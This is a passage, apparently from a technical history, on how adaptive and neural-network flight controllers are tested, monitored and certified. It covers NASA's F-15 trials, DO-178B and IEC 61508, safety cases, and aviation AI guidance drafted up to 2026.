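The two successful flights showed that such a controller could run in real time and handle failures like those its designers had chosen. They provide almost no evidence of reliability, because two successes in two flights show, at 99% confidence, only that fewer than 90% of such flights would fail.

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used a modified F-15 with a pilot on board, and gave the networks more authority in stages:

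| Stage | What the network did | When it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in 1999 | Supplied the controller with aerodynamic data | Before flight, from wind-tunnel and similar data; weights then fixed |
| First generation, about 2003 | A second network estimated corrections to those data, which went only to recorders | In flight |
| Second generation, mid-2000s | Changed the commands to the control surfaces | In flight |

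In the first stage, engineers could test the network like any other fixed program. In the second, they could study real learning without letting it affect the aircraft. However, the recorded outputs couldn't show how the closed loop would behave, because the network's mistakes didn't affect its later inputs.

In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported on the third stage. The software froze one of the F-15's horizontal tail surfaces to imitate a failure, and pilots then tried to hold formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. With the network, the response in pitch generally improved, but the response in roll showed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and add to the motion they should reduce.

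This mixed result is more informative than a clean success because the human pilot also adapts, and the proofs in the previous sections do not model the pilot. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that flight tests of adaptive controllers at NASA had shown a wider potential for such trouble. The remedy it describes contains another adaptive gain. It reduces the effect of the pilot's stick movements and pushes back on the stick to signal that it is doing so.

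### Limits and monitors

The F-15's designers ran the learning software on a separate processor and had the aircraft's conventional flight computers limit its commands before using them, rather than rely on a proof alone. The limits formed a window that could follow the network's command only slowly, so a sudden jump would hit the edge. If the command stayed there too long, the flight computers switched the network off.

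A window like this quickly stops a wild command, but slow drift can get past it. A hypothetical window that extends 2 units either way and can move by 1 unit per second would block a jump of 10 units. But if the network's command drifts up by half a unit per second, the window follows, and after 20 seconds the command has changed by 10 units without reaching the edge. A fixed outer limit can stop the drift, but it also restricts the network when it needs to make a large correction.

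Other monitors track the learning process. Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, built a tool that calculates an error bar for the network's output during operation, and tested it in simulations of the F-15. A wide error bar means that the weights are poorly determined in the present conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University proposed checking in flight whether the F-15's learning was converging, using ideas from the stability proofs, and combined this with novelty detection on the network's inputs. They could not check directly that $V$ was falling, because $V$ contains the ideal weights, which nobody knows. A monitor has to use a measurable substitute, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the substitute will fall steadily even when the system is working properly.

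*Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, by Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, separates the pursuit of performance from the job of ensuring stability. An adaptive law designed for good performance proposes a controller, and a supervisor checks that controller's recent record to determine whether it may be used. This gives stability guarantees to adaptive laws that lack them. The supervisor still has to let a bad controller act before there is a record to check, and even a short delay can be dangerous, since 17 seconds were enough to destroy the X-15.

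Switching the network off is only safe if something else can fly the aircraft. In the F-15 trials the tail had not really failed, so the pilot could return at once to a working controller and an undamaged aircraft. After real damage, the conventional controller may be unable to fly the aircraft, and a false alarm becomes dangerous because the monitor may switch off the only program that can.

NASA took a more cautious approach with the Space Launch System, the rocket for its crewed missions to the Moon. A conventional controller with fixed gains provides most of the control. An adaptive part raises the controller's overall gain within limits when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude, and lowers it when oscillation appears at undesirable frequencies. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow rotation over more than 100 trajectories.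 Like the MH-96, the system looks for oscillation, but its gain stays within a narrow range, and the designers could analyse the controller at both ends of that range using classical methods. Limiting adaptation in this way sacrifices most of the flexibility that learning offers but keeps most of the earlier evidence applicable.

### What the proofs leave open

An aircraft can crash even if its controller's stability proof is correct. In the example with a starting deviation of 1, the largest deviation is $\sqrt{1+1/g}$ and the final gain is $1+\sqrt{g+1}$. If the controller learns slowly, with $g=0.01$, the deviation reaches 10 before it decays. If it learns fast, with $g=400$, the deviation hardly grows, but the gain ends at 21, where fast dynamics like those in the Rohrs example would make the loop unstable. The theorem covers both controllers equally, so an engineer whose aircraft breaks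 at a deviation of 5 needs a bound on the deviation over the whole path.

The models behind the proofs are also local. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that designers usually start from a linear approximation that may hold only near one operating condition, and that guarantees no longer hold globally once they account for unmodelled dynamics and limits on the controls. A proof about equations also does not cover the code that implements them. The proof above assumes that the gain changes continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals, using delayed measurements. The program may also contain ordinary coding mistakes.

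Theorists were still extending the guarantees in 2026. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) considers plants with random noise and an unmodelled term $\eta_t$ that satisfies

$$|\eta_t|\le\delta\,(1+\lVert Y_t\rVert+\lVert U_t\rVert),$$

where $Y_t$ and $U_t$ collect recent outputs and controls. It proves that the system remains stable if $\delta$ is below some threshold $\delta_0$, and treats the approximation error of a neural network as part of $\eta_t$. This is more generous than a fixed limit, because the permitted error grows with the size of the motion. To use the result, an engineer still has to show that the network's error stays below the threshold in every condition the plant can reach, including those that nobody has tested.

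For some plants, no adaptive controller can succeed. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) studies systems whose next state depends on a power of the present one, with an unknown exponent. A simplified example is

$$y_{t+1}=c\,y_t^{\,b}+u_t.$$

At $y=10$, the term $cy^b$ equals 100 both for $c=1$, $b=2$ and for $c=0.1$, $b=3$, so a controller that has data only from that point can't distinguish the two cases. At $y=100$, the term is 10,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The best compromise is to subtract 55,000, which leaves the next state 45,000 away from zero in either case. At every step, the proof picks whichever possibility is worse for the control already applied, and it ends with one fixed plant and one sequence of disturbances for which the controller fails. A damaged aircraft can also diverge faster than its controller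 can learn, although aircraft do not follow such steep power laws for long.

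## Standards and safety cases

Before lives could depend on a system, its developers had to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it was safe enough. For airliner software, the accepted standard was DO-178B, which the American aviation body RTCA published in 1992 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12B. For factories and chemical plants, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing IEC 61508 in 1998. Both standards were designed for software that people write line by line, so they are hard to apply to a trained neural network.

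### From requirement to line of code

DO-178B sets no limit on how often software may fail. Developers instead have to follow a strict process, which gets stricter as the possible harm grows:

| Level | Worst result of a software failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | As for B, and each condition must be shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | As for C, and each decision must go both ways |
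| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | No coverage requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No coverage requirement |

Level A software has to meet 66 objectives and level D software only 28.

Suppose a warning lamp must come on if the oil is hot and its pressure is low, or if a leak sensor is wet. Developers refine this high-level requirement into low-level requirements, which state the exact limits (120 degrees, a pressure of 30) and are detailed enough to code from. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, which exposes forgotten requirements, and every piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

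| Test | Oil hot | Pressure low | Sensor wet | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | on |
| 2 | no | yes | no | off |
| 3 | yes | no | no | off |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | on |

If the program starts with the lamp off and a single "if" turns it on, test 1 runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision both true and false, as level B requires. Level A requires all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in temperature, tests 1 and 3 only in pressure, and tests 3 and 4 only in the sensor. If the programmer typed 300 instead of 30 for the pressure limit, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail.

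In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson calls this kind of coverage extremely costly and notes that studies had yet to confirm its benefits. Such coverage also cannot make up for a wrong requirement. Jackson gives a simplified example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to prevent reverse thrust in the air, but the requirement they wrote was to disable it unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft skimmed along a wet runway without its wheels turning, so the software disabled reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft ran off the end.

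### A trained network under DO-178B

The first step is difficult for the leak detector, which has two hidden units and nine weights and constants. "Report every leak" is a clear requirement, but nobody can derive the network's behaviour from it. Developers might instead require that the network find 90% of leaks in a stated mix of flights. They can test that, but a network that misses one leak in 20 meets the requirement, so a single missed leak doesn't prove that there is a fault.

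Tracing fails next. One hidden unit multiplies the temperature by 4. If the developers write "multiply the temperature by 4" as a low-level requirement, the code matches it perfectly, but the requirement can't be traced to anything above it, because no engineer chose 4 for a reason. Calling the training examples the requirements doesn't help, because each of thousands of examples adjusted all nine numbers, so no example accounts for any one of them. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee now writing aviation guidance for machine learning, describes the same problem. The existing standards rely on designs that people make for other people to read, but the low-level design produced by training does not trace directly to the system's purpose.

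Coverage fails in a more misleading way, because the network passes. Its code consists of multiplications, additions and the squashing function, with no decisions that depend on the input, so one test runs every line. If someone changes the weight of 4 to −4, the output for the leaking engine falls from 0.75 to 0.19 and the network misses the leak, yet coverage is still 100%. The same lines run whatever the weights are, so coverage cannot show whether the weights are correct.

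Networks whose hidden units switch on and off contain one decision per unit. But a few inputs might switch every unit both ways and still leave almost all the possible on-off patterns untested. Researchers have proposed coverage measures designed for networks. In 2021, Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* still described these as early work at NASA. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, part of its software engineering handbook, accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply and tells projects to show instead that each component of a network affects the output. That would find a useless hidden unit, but it would not distinguish a weight of −4 from a weight of 4, since both affect the output.

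Much of DO-178B still applies to neural networks. The assessors from Aston and Lloyd's Register found that developers can review and test the small program that runs the network. Developers can also control which version of the weights goes into the aircraft, but they lose this control if the network learns in flight, because the weights then change after approval.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 starts from the amount of protection a system has to provide. For a system that acts only in emergencies, each safety integrity level (SIL) allows a range of failure probabilities. Tables then recommend techniques for each level. Table A.2, on software architecture design, contains an entry called "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". In a late draft, the IEC (1997) rated it as follows, and gave a different rating to the safety check, or "safety bag":

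| Level | Allowed probability of failure per demand | AI-based fault correction | Safety bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | no recommendation | no recommendation |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | not recommended | recommended |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | not recommended | recommended |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | not recommended | recommended |

The IEC (1998) kept the table's number and title in the published edition. The draft defines "not recommended" as "positively not recommended", which is strong advice but not a ban. A developer who still uses a technique that is not recommended should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

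The entry is also narrower than people often assume. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reproduces the 2000 text of Part 7 of the standard, describes the technique as a program that forecasts faults, corrects them and supervises the system while it runs, using rules that might come directly from the specification. Livingstone's attempts to repair the stuck camera on Deep Space 1 would fit this description, but a network that recognises obstacles would not. Nevertheless, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the 2010 edition as advising against any use of AI above SIL 1.

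Part 7 describes the technique as potentially very efficient, but a note refers readers to the negative rating. The same note points to a warning that safety systems should normally discard faulty data rather than try to correct them. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself around a broken part, has the same four ratings as AI-based fault correction. The committee apparently preferred fixed, predictable responses over clever repairs. It did not object to AI in a safety check, since its only reference for the safety bag is a 1986 conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety. ELEKTRA's rule-based safety channel was a check of this kind.

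Other requirements in IEC 61508 are also hard for a neural network to meet, even though they don't mention AI. Developers have to verify that adjustable parameters are protected against "erroneous, inconsistent or unreasonable values", unauthorised changes and corruption. A checksum can detect corrupted weights, but nobody can tell whether a weight of 4 is unreasonable just by looking at it.

Changes to a learning controller are even harder to assure. After any modification, the IEC highly recommends checking the changed module again and, at SIL 3 and 4, validating the complete system again. A controller that updates its weights ten times a second makes 36,000 modifications an hour. Evidence from past use doesn't help either. Under Part 7, 690,000 runs without a safety-related failure count as evidence for a failure probability below $10^{-5}$, at 99.9% confidence, but developers must record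 exactly which version ran, and a learning controller has a new version after every update.

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) give two reasons why it would be difficult for the IEC to add tables of techniques for machine learning to its standard. First, new techniques should be as effective as the existing ones at the same safety integrity level (SIL), but the standard never states how effective those are. Its numerical targets cover random hardware faults, whereas it treats all software faults as design faults. Second, common classifiers get between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs wrong even after careful development, far more than the one in 10,000 that SIL 4 allows. This comparison is rough, because one misread image need not make the whole system fail. The lack of a measure of effectiveness is the more serious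 problem, because without one a committee has no basis for deciding which techniques belong in the tables.

### The safety case

Britain also made wide use of safety cases, which are arguments that a particular installation or system is safe. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the public inquiry recommended that operators should have to make such an argument for each installation, and a 1992 law required them to submit one. The nuclear industry already used safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence came to require them from its contractors. By the time Jackson wrote, the ministry wanted a software reliability case even from companies bidding for a contract.

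A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two and states its assumptions. The developers choose the techniques, but they have to show why the results support the claim for this system. Jackson wants an outside assessor to be able to check the case with much less effort than it took to write. The argument should leave no gaps for the assessor to fill by intuition. For example, it should not assume without good reason that two components fail independently.

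Suppose an airline wants to use the leak detector only as an adviser. Mechanics inspect every engine before each flight and at present find 99% of leaks. With a leak before one flight in 1,000, ten aircraft per million flights take off with a leak that nobody noticed. The network will look at the sensor readings first, and if it reports a leak, the mechanics will take the engine apart. The main claim is that fewer aircraft will then take off with a leak. The argument might have three steps:

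| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The network reports at least 90% of leaks | It reported all 44 leaks in a held-out test, which supports this claim at 99% confidence |
| 2. Mechanics find every leak that the network reports | Taking the engine apart exposes any leak |
| 3. If the network reports no leak, mechanics still find 99% of the leaks it missed | Inspection records from before the airline had the network |

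If all three claims are true, at most $0.1\times0.01$ of the leaks get past both the network and the mechanics. That is one aircraft per million flights instead of ten.

Step 3 is the weakest. The records come from mechanics who had no network, and mechanics who have just read "no leak" may look less carefully. The leaks that the network misses may also be small ones that are hard for mechanics to find. If mechanics find only half of these, then $0.1\times0.5$ of all leaks go unnoticed, or 50 per million flights, and the adviser has made unnoticed leaks five times as common. The risk is unchanged if mechanics find 90% of the leaks that the network misses.

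The airline could run a trial with 44 leaking engines that the network has passed as healthy. If mechanics found the leak in all of them, the airline could claim with 99% confidence that mechanics find more than 90% of the leaks the network misses. But a network that misses at most one leak in ten would have to examine about 440 leaking engines to produce 44 misses, and mechanics who know they are in a trial may inspect more carefully than usual.

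A developer could follow every step of DO-178B for the network's code without considering how mechanics react to it. The safety case exposes this problem because its claim is about leaking aircraft rather than software, but only if someone thinks of step 3, and the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

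### Networks as advisers in 2001

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive published Paulo Lisboa's *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*, a review of many fields in which organisations were using neural networks or planning to. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, which cites the review, names medical systems, industrial process control and defence as typical areas. It reports that networks in such systems had been restricted to giving advice, because nobody had argued convincingly that they were safe enough to do more. Learning controllers did fly on the X-36 and the F-15, but those flights were research trials.

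Restricting a network to advice limits the damage it can do directly, but makes safety depend on how people use the advice. The leak detector shows that this use may be the hardest part to support with evidence. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* proposed safety requirements for a network's behaviour, which could serve as claims in a safety case. It also acknowledged that it is difficult to keep the adaptability that makes networks useful while providing an acceptable safety argument.

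### Aviation guidance in 2026

By 2026 a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE had spent seven years on guidance for machine learning in aviation. The draft is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. An SAE ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the draft as due at the end of the year.

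As of August 2025, the draft covered only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. The committee explicitly excluded learning in operation to limit risk. It also excluded any function above level C, so the draft did not cover networks whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. This limit also makes evidence easier to gather. Safety guidance generally allows major failures up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that a thousand copies running in parallel could demonstrate in 19 days at 99% confidence.

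The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards regulation. Its concept papers replace part of the trace from requirement to code with "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process. Developers state requirements for the data, keep separate sets for training, validation and testing, and give measurable guarantees of how well the network will do on new inputs. Brat's work on such networks shows that this evidence can easily mislead. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the test score overstates how well the network will do on new images. To avoid this, NASA's researchers assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

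EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to comments in September 2026. These rules cover AI that assists people or works with them. They exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn in operation, according to 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, an unofficial summary. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

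In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds symbolic AI (which includes expert systems) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). A controller can do all its trial and error in a simulator, and its developers can then fix the weights before it flies, so adding reinforcement learning does not amount to accepting learning in flight. EUROCAE plans a report, due in mid-2027, on how ED-324 would have to change for reinforcement learning.

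### Functional safety and NASA

In 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in the safety systems that IEC 61508 covers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has the identical text. An annex describes how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. The report lists problems for verification and validation, including the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage, both of which Rushby had described for expert systems in 1988. It suggests remedies such as a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits, diverse components and statistical evaluation.

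The report warns that continuously improving a model through learning undermines earlier verification. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a response to the report, still called the verification and validation of machine learning in safety-critical systems an open question. The report sets no requirements. These are supposed to come in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) presented as the next step towards a European standard.

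Railways remain cautious about AI. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to the European railway software standard would acknowledge the potential of AI and machine learning in areas that are not critical to safety.

NASA rules out less than the aviation committees do. Its handbook recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. The safety case must list hazards, conditions of use and remaining risk. The handbook also recommends that projects monitor whether inputs drift from the training data and set thresholds for retraining in advance. It covers large language models and autonomous agents, but warns that there is still no provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles.

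Most networks in use have weights that stay fixed between releases, but NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, a short article from February 2026, describes AI systems in general as continuing to learn after deployment and calls for continuous testing. The handbook neither prohibits learning in operation nor gives criteria for accepting it. To let a controller learn in flight, a project would have to write a safety case covering every set of weights the controller might reach and persuade the approving authority to accept it.
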